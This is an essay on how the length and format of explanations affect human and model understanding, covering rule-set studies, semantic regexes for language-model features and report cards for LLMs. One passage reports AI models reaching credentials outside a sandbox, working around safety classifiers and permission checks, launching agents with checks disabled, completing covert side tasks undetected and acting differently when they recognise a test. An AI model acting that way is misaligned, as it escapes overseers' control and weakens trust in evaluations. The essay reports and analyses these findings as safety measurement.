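Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, wrote their own decision sets so that they could control each aspect of the rules. The rules described what aliens liked to eat or which medicines suited them, because participants would have no prior knowledge of these subjects. In the task, called verification, participants saw observations, such as "weekend" and "coughing", and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation agreed with the rules.

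*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), by largely the same team, added two tasks. Participants worked out a recommendation themselves in the simulation task, and in the counterfactual task they judged whether changing one observation would change the alien's satisfaction with a recommendation.

The first study recruited 600 people and analysed 452. The second recruited 900 and analysed 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions. Both studies varied three aspects of the rules:

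- Length: the rule sets had between two and ten lines, and each line's output had two or five terms.
- New concepts: the rules used between one and five extra concepts. For example, "windy" could stand for "checking the news or coughing". Some rule sets defined the name on a separate line, and others wrote out the full phrase wherever it applied.
- Repeated terms: each observation appeared in the rules up to five times.

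The table gives the estimated change in response time for correct answers. Each range covers the food and medicine versions.

| Change to the rule set | Verification only (2018) | Three tasks (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 seconds | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each output | 1.3 to 1.7 seconds | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more concept | 4.6 to 8.4 seconds | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
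| Concepts written out instead of named | 12 to 15 seconds less | 8 to 13 seconds less |
| One more repetition of each observation | 2.1 to 2.4 seconds | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not significant) |

Lage and colleagues estimated that response time rose by around 10 seconds across the full range of lengths they tested, and by around 20 seconds across the full range of new concepts. In their length experiment, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, a larger difference than that between two lines and ten.

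Accuracy changed little. In the 2019 study, none of the changes to the rules had a statistically significant effect on it. In the medicine version of the 2018 study, accuracy fell slightly as rule sets got longer and rose slightly with more concepts. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that harder rules may sometimes make people slow down and think more carefully.

People may still make more mistakes with longer rule sets. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty would mainly have shown up as extra time. They also excluded people who couldn't do the practice questions, and no rule set had more than ten lines, not counting definitions. They cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people predicted the output of a house-price model less accurately when its description was longer.

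### Why counting words or rules is not enough

Counting rules gives every line equal weight, but one more concept added as much time as one and a half to two more lines in the 2018 study and five or six in the 2019 study. The 2019 study fixed how often each observation appeared as the rule set grew, which may have made the extra lines easier to skip. The results don't support treating a concept as equal to any fixed number of lines.

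Naming a concept can even shorten a rule set while increasing the reader's effort. A five-word phrase used four times takes 20 words, whereas defining a one-word name and using it four times takes about ten. The name gives a shorter description length, but participants in both studies were faster when the rules spelled the phrase out. Part of the delay with names came from having more lines to read, though Narayanan and colleagues thought the effect was too large for that alone to explain.

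The experiments used each concept only a few times, and every question involved a different alien, so participants had no chance to become familiar with a name. An auditor who used the same rules for months might well come to prefer named concepts, just as doctors say "diabetes" without spelling out its definition each time.

### Reading once and applying many times

A description's word count gives an estimate of how long it takes to read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with a total of 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute.

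The table applies the average to several descriptions from earlier sections and to a rule set of the size MUSE allows. It assumes three words per condition in a rule, plus "if", "and", "then" and the answer, and five words per question in a tree.

| Description | Approximate words | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence on weapons and poisons | 9 | 2 seconds |
| 20 rules with ten conditions each | 840 | 3.5 minutes |
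| Short list for Adult Income (553 rules) | 14,400 | 1 hour |
| Tree for Amazon reviews (5,535 nodes) | 16,600 | 70 minutes |
| Full list for Adult Income (12,802 rules) | 333,000 | 23 hours |

These times are probably too low, because rules are denser than ordinary prose and the reader may need to remember them. Brysbaert cites Ronald Carver's estimates of 200 words per minute for learning a text and 138 for memorising it, but finds no evidence of distinct reading speeds beyond the difference between reading and scanning. At 138 words per minute, the 553 rules would take an hour and three quarters.

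A person reads the description once but applies it to every new input. If reading takes *R* seconds and each prediction takes *a* seconds, *n* predictions take *R* + *n*·*a* seconds. As with the two-part code, the first term is fixed and the second grows with the number of inputs.

For example, eight extra lines of 12 words each take about 24 seconds to read. At the rates in the two alien studies, they also add 9 to 28 seconds to every answer. Over 100 cases, that adds up to 15 to 47 minutes, so readers spend almost all the extra time applying the rules.

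The format affects the time needed to read all the rules differently from the time needed to make one prediction. The Amazon tree takes over an hour to read in full, but one prediction requires at most 38 questions, which take less than a minute to read if someone has already calculated the filter values. Checking the 553 income rules one by one could take between 9 and 35 minutes per person classified, if the time per line stayed the same far beyond the ten lines tested. Sorting the rules by their first few features would make this much faster, as alphabetical order does in a dictionary, without changing the word count.

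### Experiments from 2026

Rawshan, Wang and Lim (*Rules or Weights?*, 2026) tested 340 people on descriptions of two neural networks, one that rated wines and one that judged whether mushrooms were edible. Participants saw a decision tree with two or three levels of questions, a list of three or six weights to multiply and add, or a mix of the two. The researchers chose cases so that every description matched its network 90% of the time.

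Length had no significant effect. However, a third level adds only one question to a path, and the experiment didn't test any tree close to thousands of nodes.

Seeing the tree made more difference. Participants correctly predicted the network's output in 79% of mushroom cases and 75% of wine cases with the tree on screen, but in only 64% of each from memory. Participants who learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights on screen. From memory, they predicted 72% of wine cases correctly, which was better than the tree group. With the descriptions on screen, they did worse than the tree group on mushrooms.

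Participants who could see a tree scored well below the 90% they could have reached by following it exactly. If their mistakes were independent of the tree's, they followed it correctly in only about 81% to 86% of cases. In this experiment, readers' errors therefore lowered accuracy at least as much as the tree's errors did.

Other recent work suggests that the kind of information matters as well as the amount. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested explanations of a language model's answers that contained one, two or three pieces of evidence. At every length, whole sentences quoted from the source text were more useful for predicting the model than isolated words. For image classifiers, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people were most accurate when explanations contained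 eight or fewer concepts.

People may also prefer a shorter description without understanding it any better. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), participants compared an equation for loan or fraud decisions with three simplified rules. Their answers about how a feature affected the prediction were 92% to 100% correct with all four versions, but they found the simplified rules easier. Finance and risk professionals most often preferred a rule that gave only the direction of each effect, while AI researchers preferred rules that assigned points. Participants didn't see how well each version predicted, so their choices don't show how much accuracy they would have given up for simplicity.

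Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, instead kept the amount of information constant and varied its correctness. They showed 200 people wavy curves and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each one. The AI's classification depended on whether a certain stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Coloured highlights overlapped with this stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

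After 20 practice rounds, the four groups predicted 69%, 63%, 54% and 53% of the answers respectively, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the first two groups was inconclusive, but the drop in accuracy from 85% to 70% overlap was statistically significant. Shortening a description may therefore do little harm at first and then make it almost useless to readers, though overlap with a highlighted region isn't the same as fidelity.

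Even with perfect highlights, many participants stayed close to chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern the AI used. Some predicted the AI's answers well but named the wrong pattern. People reading rules can also misidentify which feature matters, and a short description can encourage this mistake.

### Short, faithful and misleading

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) object in *How do I fool you?* that a description can match a model's outputs while hiding the feature readers most need to know about. In their simplest example, two features are always equal. The model outputs yes when the second feature is zero or more, and the description predicts yes when the first one is. The description has perfect fidelity on this data but names the wrong feature. A two-part code can't distinguish the two rules, because they are equally long and neither needs corrections.

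They studied the problem using bail decisions, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should or shouldn't use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often approved previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring both features the students wanted. One of its rules classed African American men who didn't pay rent as risky. The model was itself a decision set, so the researchers could show some participants exactly how it worked. They also used a modified version of MUSE to produce three descriptions of it.

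In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one description and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Description with race, gender, jail and court appearances | 98.9% | 10% |
| Description with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Description with jail and court appearances only | 98.2% | 88% |

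The last description has eight rules and about 130 words, and takes roughly half a minute to read. It could leave out race and gender because other features in the data carried much of the same information. The researchers had warned participants that the rules showed correlations, not causes, but most still trusted the model. Their written reasons were mainly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules.

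With about ten people in each group, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 10% and 70% or more is too large to dismiss. The study also measured trust, not prediction. The misleading description would predict the model very well for defendants like those in the data, but it would fail to predict, for example, whether the model would change its answer if the same defendant had a different race.

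Anyone who can query the model can therefore test the description by changing only the sensitive feature in a set of records and comparing the model's outputs with the description's predictions. In the example with two equal features, fidelity would fall from 100% to zero on inputs where one feature is positive and the other negative. Lakkaraju and Bastani similarly recommend research on descriptions that capture causes. But some altered records may describe people who could hardly exist, and the model's behaviour on them may not matter in practice.

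Their other remedy is to let readers explore the model. With MUSE, a judge can request rules grouped by race or gender, even if the standard description mentions neither. When six other students from the same pool could do this, only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish how well this works, and the reader has to know which feature to ask about.

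## Prose and structured patterns for the same language-model features

The rule sets in the previous section often differed in content as well as format, so it is hard to tell how much the format mattered. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares two formats on the same features, taken from GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. A separate language model described the features in ordinary English and in a compact pattern language.

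A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. A feature is a direction in the space of these numbers that tends to correspond to a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the numbers as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. This step requires access to the model's internals. After that, Boggust and colleagues mostly treated each feature as a black box that takes a text and returns an activation, which measures how strongly the feature responds.

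### The pattern language

Semantic regexes are named after regular expressions, a notation programmers use to search text. Boggust and colleagues surveyed thousands of features by hand and added elements to the semantic regex language until it could describe all of them.

| Element | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | "color", "colors", "coloring" and other forms of the word |
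| Field | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" and other colours |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state" but not in "blue skies" |
| Optional mark | `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` | "a red rose" and "a daisy" |

Elements written side by side match one after the other, as in the last row. A vertical bar between two elements means that either can match.

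In their conference slides, Boggust and colleagues show one feature in both formats. It responds to forms of "cover" in phrases such as "journalists who covered the story". The prose description begins "Verbs related to journalism that denote the act of covering or reporting events" and adds that the context is often critical. It has 119 characters, while the pattern has 41:

`@{:context journalism:}([:lexeme cover:])`

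A reader of the prose might expect the feature to respond to "reported" as well, but the pattern allows only forms of "cover".

Character counts understate the difference in length, because 26 of the pattern's 41 characters are brackets and labels. Each word takes 15 bits to encode with the numbered list of 32,768 words used earlier for the chatbot's refusals. The pattern's two words therefore take 30 bits, plus a few more for its structure, while the 20 words of prose take 300 bits. A code that exploited the predictability of English would need fewer bits for the prose.

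### Writing and scoring the descriptions

GPT-4o-mini wrote all the descriptions. The prompt for each pattern contained a definition of the pattern language, four worked examples and ten texts that strongly activated the feature, with the activating words marked. Boggust and colleagues compared the patterns with descriptions from two established prose methods. One method uses five texts with a number beside each word and usually produces a short phrase. The other uses 20 texts with marked words and usually produces a full sentence.

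GPT-4o-mini also scored the descriptions in separate calls. Three of the six measures were:

- Clarity: the scoring model writes new texts to fit the description, and the researchers check whether these activate the feature more than random texts do. A score of 0 is no better than chance.
- Detection: the scoring model sees 50 texts that activate the feature and 50 random ones, and judges which fit the description. Guessing scores 0.5.
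- Purity: the scoring model rates how well each text fits, and the score shows how well the ratings pick out the activating texts.

Detection is the closest of these measures to fidelity. A description that is slightly too broad can still score well on it, because random texts rarely expose the mistake. Clarity can also give a high score to a description that is slightly too narrow, because the model can write good examples from a description that covers only some of what activates the feature.

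*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of the first problem. Suppose a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", but every "Tom" in the collected texts follows "Hello". The description "the word Tom" would then get a perfect score. In an informal check with ordinary regular expressions, about half the descriptions were almost perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

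Testing on equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts also makes the descriptions look better than they are. If a feature activates on one text in 100 and a reader judges 81% of both kinds correctly, only about 4% of the texts the reader picks out will activate it.

### Length, accuracy and consistency

The lengths below are medians over features from both models. The other figures are for GPT-2.

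| Method | Length (characters) | Clarity | Detection | Purity | Identical on repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 41 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 33.6% |
| Short prose | 55 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Long prose | 139 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.0% |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that the patterns are as accurate as prose, but their results support this only for clarity, where the patterns and the long prose were within 0.02 of each other on all three sets of features. The long prose led by 0.05 to 0.07 on detection and by 0.12 to 0.19 on purity. The researchers report ruling out a shortfall of more than 5% on only five of the 18 combinations of measure and feature set.

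Whether structured patterns or short prose scores better depends on the model that writes and scores the descriptions. With GPT-4o-mini, the patterns scored better on four of five measures in a sample of 520 GPT-2 features. With the more capable GPT-4o, short prose scored better on four of the five, though some margins were tiny. Both models worked from a brief definition of the pattern language, and Boggust and colleagues saw them misread its elements. Some of the patterns' lost accuracy may therefore come from the models being unfamiliar with the language.

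Extra length probably explains little of the long prose's lead. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked a model to describe 2,240 features in 15, 30 or 60 words. The descriptions averaged 23, 29 and 35 words. A second model used each description to rank three texts by activation, and got the whole order right 57.3%, 58.9% and 60.2% of the time, so twelve more words added less than three percentage points. The long prose method also had twice as many example texts as the pattern method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

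A reader of patterns must first learn the pattern language. The definition given to the scoring model has about 1,200 characters, and each pattern is about 98 characters shorter than the long prose. The patterns therefore save more characters than the definition adds after about a dozen features. Compared with the short prose, they do so only after more than 80 features.

For the last column of the table, GPT-4o-mini described each feature five times from different samples of activating texts. Identical descriptions make duplicate features easier to find. In Gemma, for example, two features in different layers (successive stages of processing) both respond to the word "Advertisement". Their patterns were the same, but one prose description referred to the word and the other to "advertisement markers". The test compares wording, however, and differently worded descriptions can lead to the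 same predictions. Longer descriptions also have more places to differ.

Boggust and colleagues then used the patterns to compare layers, taking 1,000 features from each. Later layers needed patterns with more elements, and a larger share of those elements were fields. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend using rules derived from GPT-2's weights. Features in higher layers generally needed more rules and were still described with lower fidelity.

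### A study with 24 experts

Boggust and colleagues recruited 24 AI experts from their own organisation and chose 12 GPT-2 features. Each participant saw patterns for three features and long prose for three others. For each description, the participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation of the near miss.

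Participants did at least as well with the patterns as with the prose on 9 of the 12 features. Extra detail in the prose sometimes misled them. One feature responded to "expected to", and its prose description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. A participant therefore offered a sentence about not knowing the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, but it activated the feature strongly. Another feature responded to times followed by "p.m.". Everyone who saw the pattern `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` included "p.m." in their phrases, but one participant who read the prose took the description to mean any time in the evening.

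The prose descriptions did much better than the patterns on two features because the patterns were too terse. One of these features responded strongly to days of the week when they appeared in full sentences. Given `[:field days of the week:]`, many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The prose, "days of the week indicating specific events", prompted longer phrases and stronger activations. Neither format has a standard way to state how strongly a feature activates, even though that is what the feature outputs.

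With 24 people reading six descriptions each, only about six saw each feature in each format, so the result for any one feature is uncertain. The study also can't show how often each method produces a good description, because the researchers picked features that had accurate descriptions in both formats. Like clarity, the task depends on producing examples, where the patterns do best. A task that asked people to predict a feature's response to a given text might have favoured the long prose.

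Participants learned the language easily, and asked more questions about how to interpret the prose than the patterns. They had a reminder of the notation beside each pattern, and as AI specialists, many probably already knew regular expressions. Unlike the experiments on rule sets, the study didn't time participants.

### The part of the description that sits in the reader

Boggust and colleagues give the 18-character pattern `[:field musician:]` as an example of a description that is too terse. The feature responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but the pattern wrongly implies that "guitarist" would activate it too. Even a reader who guessed that the pattern meant names would have to supply them from memory.

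The knowledge a reader needs to use a pattern can take many more bits to describe than the pattern itself. Suppose a field contains 1,000 of the 32,768 words in the numbered list. Naming the field takes 15 bits, but identifying its members for a reader who doesn't know the field takes about 6,450. If the feature responds to only 600 of the 1,000 words, telling a knowledgeable reader which ones takes about another 970 bits, compared with about 4,300 to list the 600 words from scratch. A two-part code that counts only the pattern's characters therefore omits most of the information needed for the prediction.

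The same pattern can therefore have different fidelity for different readers. Someone who knows little about music will miss names that a fan would recognise. Models also vary in how they interpret patterns, as they do in how they apply lists of principles. When Zhang and Wang paired two explaining models with two judging models, the measured gap in accuracy between the most active features and the rest ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points.

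Prose depends on the reader in the same way and often gives less guidance. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) notes that "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. More than 30% of the descriptions it examined contained the phrase "related to". Readers can't ask for clarification as they could in conversation. The paper suggests using a programming language instead, which would remove much of the ambiguity but require training.

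Semantic regexes only partly follow this advice. Their symbols leave little to interpretation, apart from details such as whether "fruit" also matches "Fruit", but a field can be as vague as the word it contains. Descriptions of later-layer features use more fields, so counting elements probably understates how much longer they would be than those for earlier layers if every field were written out.

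Friedman and colleagues' rules give some idea of how long an explicit description can get. A typical rule predicts that a feature will respond when "then" follows an earlier "If". They found that around 100 such rules described most features well, although these were features of GPT-2's attention layers, not the ones Boggust and colleagues described. Some features also needed exceptions. One responded to the ends of web addresses, but less strongly if "twitter" appeared earlier. The pattern language cannot express such exceptions, which prose can add in a few words.

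People can recognise what a feature responds to without a written description. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), participants saw texts that activated a feature alongside one that didn't, and had to find the odd one out by working out what the others had in common. They succeeded 65% of the time on average over 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing.

### Features that respond to unrelated things

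Some features respond to several things with no obvious connection, a property called polysemanticity. In a mild case, a pattern can list the alternatives, as in `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`. When there were more alternatives, GPT-4o-mini produced long lists that included "by", an opening bracket, "last" and "then", all under the context "syntax". In prose too, an accurate list grows with each new trigger, while a general phrase that covers every trigger also covers many texts that don't activate the feature. Readers can also rely less on what they already know, because no familiar concept connects the triggers.

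*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gave each feature five prose descriptions. Its method, PRISM, collects 1,000 texts that strongly activate a feature, sorts them into five groups by meaning and has a language model describe each group. The researchers then measured how often a text written to fit a description activated the feature more than an unrelated text did. For single neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that gives one description.

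Part of this gain comes from picking the best of five descriptions after seeing the scores. When the researchers gave each neuron five descriptions borrowed from other neurons, the best still scored 0.65. PRISM's own descriptions also averaged 0.65, and a reader wouldn't know in advance which one to trust. For sparse-autoencoder features, the kind Boggust and colleagues described, even the best of PRISM's five descriptions did no better than a rival method's. Both scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

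Failures on hard features may matter more than average scores suggest, because the averages count every feature equally. Zhang and Wang ranked features by share of total activation. In the experiment with different word limits, descriptions of the top quarter were 4 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the rest, and allowing more words didn't close the gap. The pattern was less consistent in larger models. For three models in the Qwen family, descriptions of the top quarter were less accurate in only 42% to 50% of the feature sets tested.

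## Report cards and sample answers for language models

A single feature responds to a few kinds of text, whereas a whole language model answers physics questions, writes code and turns down requests. A summary of its behaviour can be almost any length, and *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes two extremes. A single statistic, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly, is easy to compare but hides the differences between models with the same score. A file of every question and answer preserves everything but soon becomes too long to read. Like the list of 100 refused requests, it also gives little direct help in predicting new outputs.

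Written assessments fall in between. Researchers had mostly written them by hand, with no standard method. Yang and colleagues instead had one language model write a page or two about another, then tested whether a reader could recognise the second model's answers from the text.

### What a single rate conveys

Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from the rest of a computer system. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). A reader who knows only this rate should predict "no" every time, and will be right in 96.9% of scenarios. The rate leaves about 0.2 bits of uncertainty per scenario, which is the added length a summary would need to identify the exceptions.

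Over 1,000 scenarios with 31 exceptions, the corrections take 199 bits. Suppose 30 of the 31 exceptions occurred among 100 scenarios in which the model could not finish its task without outside files. A reader who knew this would need only about 99 bits of corrections. Even if the extra fact took 30 bits to state, the total would fall by about a third. Fidelity would stay at 96.9%, because the model would still stay inside the sandbox in 70 of those 100 scenarios, so the reader would still predict that it stays inside in every scenario. The extra fact would be very useful to someone deciding which sessions to supervise, but it would not improve a score based on yes-or-no predictions.

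The same test gave 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. At 39%, the uncertainty is 0.96 bits per scenario, almost as much as for a coin toss. A single rate therefore describes the newer models well on this test but Mythos 5 poorly, although it is equally short in both cases.

Some rates are hard to turn into predictions. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least six out of ten for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. A score of six means that the model internally treats the situation as a test and that this affects a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the resulting change in behaviour. Without that estimate, the sandbox rate of 3.1% is also harder to use, because it will be too low for ordinary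 use if Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it recognises a test.

### A system card of 210 pages

AI companies publish rates like these in system cards, which are reports on the testing of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, and its table of contents goes up to page 210. The four-page summary at the front has a little over 1,400 words and takes about six minutes to read at 238 words per minute. If the pages average 300 words, the whole card would take nearly four and a half hours, not counting the charts.

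According to the summary, Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very occasionally starting other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A reader who always predicts that an output contains no such behaviour will be right more than 99.99% of the time, and correcting the errors takes at most 0.0015 bits per output.

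A million completions could still contain up to 100 such cases. A long task can involve many completions, so the share of tasks affected may be higher. The rate counts only the cases that monitoring caught. Anthropic reports that the model is among the best it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Much of the remaining length comes from repeating similar measurements on different kinds of input. For example, the card has separate parts on prompt injection (instructions hidden in material a model reads) for coding, computer use and web browsing. Someone who plans to use the model in a browser can turn straight to page 88 and skip the other two parts.

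The card is also shorter because it assumes readers know about earlier models. In the summary, Anthropic describes overall misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 as slightly worse than in Opus 5 and better than in Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. This brief comparison is informative for readers who know those models but nearly useless to others.

A summary for regular readers can be shorter still. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card for the next version and concentrates on what is new, skipping the account of the model's training because it hardly differs from earlier ones. In terms of the two-part code, the receiver already has the old description, so the sender transmits only the changes. A newcomer would have to read the earlier cards first.

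### How PRESS writes a report card

Yang and colleagues' report cards are much shorter and cover one subject each. A card has about ten entries, each naming a skill and describing the model's performance in a few sentences. According to its physics card, for instance, Meta's Llama 3 70B applies the equations of motion correctly but misidentifies the force pairs in Newton's third law.

A program called PRESS (Progressive Refinement for Effective Skill Summarization) produces the cards. One language model, the evaluator, writes about another, the student. In the main experiments the evaluator was Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

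1. The evaluator reads eight questions with the student's answers and drafts a card.
2. It reads another eight and writes a temporary card about those alone.
3. If the two cards together are within a length threshold, PRESS joins them end to end. If they are longer, the evaluator merges them into one card.
4. PRESS repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has completed five rounds, enough to cover 40 answers.

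Yang and colleagues limit each report card to 768 words and 12 entries. The evaluator can keep every detail until a card reaches one of these limits, and must then drop details or replace several observations with a more general one.

PRESS differs most from a method based on description length in how it decides what to include. PREMISE, the program that describes a classifier's errors, calculates how many bits each pattern saves before keeping it. PRESS relies on the evaluator's judgement and never checks how much worse a reader would predict the student's behaviour without a given sentence. A vivid but rare mistake could therefore take up space that would be better used for a more common one.

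### Matching cards to answers

Yang and colleagues tested whether the cards distinguish one model from another. They gave another language model, the guesser, two models' cards and both models' answers to a three-question quiz. The guesser had to match each card to a set of answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 405B as the guesser and compared nine models in pairs, with 8,640 trials per subject.

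The researchers compared the cards with two alternatives. In one, the guesser saw each student's answers to four sample questions (two in world history, where the questions are long) instead of the cards. The other used only which student had the higher overall score in the subject. It marked the quiz, assigned the better set of answers to that student, and broke ties at random.

| Subject | Correct matches from knowing which model scores higher | From report cards | From sample answers |
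|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (high school) | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| Mathematics (college) | 68% | 71% | 64% |
| Physics (high school) | 70% | 73% | 59% |
| Chemistry (high school) | 70% | 71% | 59% |
| Machine learning | 65% | 66% | 63% |
| World history (high school) | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| Biology (high school) | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| AI risk: consent to harmful changes | 56% | 74% | 90% |
| AI risk: short-sighted rewards | 60% | 80% | 95% |
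| Chinese grammar | not tested | 78% | 82% |

In the seven academic subjects, the cards matched or beat the sample answers, but they added little to knowing which model was stronger. Their lead over that knowledge alone was at most three percentage points. It was one point in chemistry, history and machine learning, and zero in biology.

Ranking two models takes one bit, which names the stronger one. A pair of report cards would take about 27,000 bits, at 15 bits per word and the average of 899 words per card found in a smaller experiment. In physics, using the cards instead of the ranking reduces the corrections from 0.88 to 0.84 bits per quiz. At that rate, it would take more than 600,000 quizzes to offset the cards' extra length.

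This comparison somewhat disadvantages the cards. The ranking method had the correct answers to the quiz, whereas the guesser had to work out which answers were right. A three-question quiz also gives a card few chances to be useful, since an entry about Newton's third law, for example, helps only if a question involves it. And no description can distinguish two models that give the same answers, so the low scores in biology and history may be due more to similar models than to poor cards. Yang and colleagues found that pairs with a larger gap in ability were generally easier to tell apart.

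Matching also differs from prediction because the guesser is given the answers. One question was how many ways there are to choose three playing cards of different suits. The correct answer is 4 × 13³ = 8,788, but Llama 3 8B calculated 13 × 12 × 11 = 1,716. Its report card listed trouble with combinations and probabilities. A reader of the card could have expected a mistake and recognised this one afterwards, but couldn't have predicted the answer 1,716.

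The result also depends on which model reads the cards. In the smaller experiment, which used four subjects and fewer students, Llama 3.1 405B used the cards to match 78% of physics quizzes correctly. Llama 3 70B matched 68%, and Llama 3 8B matched 44%, no better than a coin toss.

### Prose against examples

Yang and colleagues also compared the two formats by length. On these subjects, the cards were shorter and led to more correct matches (69% with an average of 899 words) than the sample answers (61% with 1,694 words).

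However, each card drew on up to 40 answers, while the guesser saw only four when it relied on samples. The experiment therefore shows that a summary of many answers can be better than a few of the answers themselves, but not which format is better for presenting the same evidence. Yang and colleagues stopped at four because of the guesser's limited context length, the amount of text it could take in at once. They also picked the samples at random, and four answers chosen to illustrate the student's typical mistakes might have done better at the same length.

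The cards' format also mattered. With Llama 3 70B as the guesser, cards with separate entries averaged 69% over the four subjects. Cards with nested entries under headings such as "strength" and "weakness" averaged 67%, and cards written as a single paragraph averaged 62.5%. Separate entries are probably easier to check against a particular question, much as a reader of a decision set can go straight to the rule that fits.

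On the AI-risk questions, matching was much more accurate with sample answers than with report cards. The first set of questions is about whether a model consents to changes that would make it less helpful, harmless or honest, such as promoting medical cannabis for every illness. On this set, 90% of matches were correct with sample answers and 74% with report cards. On the second set, the figures were 95% and 80%.

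Style probably explains much of this lead. Some models regularly used stock phrases such as "As an AI language model", and a guesser that saw the same phrase in a sample and a quiz could match them without considering what the model had agreed to. Yang and colleagues designed the cards to avoid describing style. An example shows such habits without added description, including ones a summary writer wouldn't think to mention.

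To remove the style from the quizzes, the researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase each answer on the academic subjects. Paraphrasing didn't disguise the answers to the risk questions well enough, so the researchers deleted the reasoning from those and kept only the final choice, such as "(A)". Accuracy fell more with the sample answers than with the cards, and the cards now gave the highest accuracy.

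Whether style should count depends on what the reader wants to predict. An auditor who needs to know whether a model will accept a harmful change can ignore its phrasing, but a teacher trying to recognise AI-written homework can't. Reducing answers to letters also removes the model's reasons. A model that refuses a change because it would hurt people would give the same letter as one that refuses because it can't alter its own programming. If two models choose the same letters throughout a quiz, even a reader with perfect descriptions of both can't tell them apart by their answers.

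On the risk questions, the cards were much more useful than knowing which model scored higher, as that knowledge allowed only 56% and 60% correct matches. A ranking is therefore a poor summary of how the models differ on these questions. But these figures come from the original answers, and the cards may have helped the guesser recognise tone as well as choices.

### Rankings from cards

A guesser might match the cards by a quirk unrelated to ability, so Yang and colleagues also tested whether the cards rank the students in the right order. They call this faithfulness, and it is narrower than fidelity.

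They used Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Every model starts at 1,200 points, and each comparison between two models counts as a game. A model with rating R is expected to score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R)/400)),

and its new rating is R + 32(S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Between equals, E is one half, so the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. An upset moves the ratings further.

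Yang and colleagues calculated two sets of ratings for 17 models. For the first, a model won a game if it answered an exam question correctly and its opponent didn't. For the second, GPT-4o-mini read two models' report cards and picked the better model. They measured the agreement between the two sets with R², which is 1 when one set predicts the other perfectly.

Ratings from the cards agreed best with the exam results, ahead of ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers, and ratings from sample answers, even when the researchers averaged ten runs with different samples. The cards needed only two comparisons for each pair of models, while the exam needed 120, but the evaluator first had to read the answers and write the cards.

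A poor description can still get a high R². A table of 17 exam scores would put the models in nearly the same order as the exam-based ratings, but a reader couldn't learn from it how a model handles Newton's third law. A card could also credit a strong student with the wrong skills and still win its games. The test shows that a reader can recover an overall grade from the prose, but it doesn't check the individual entries.

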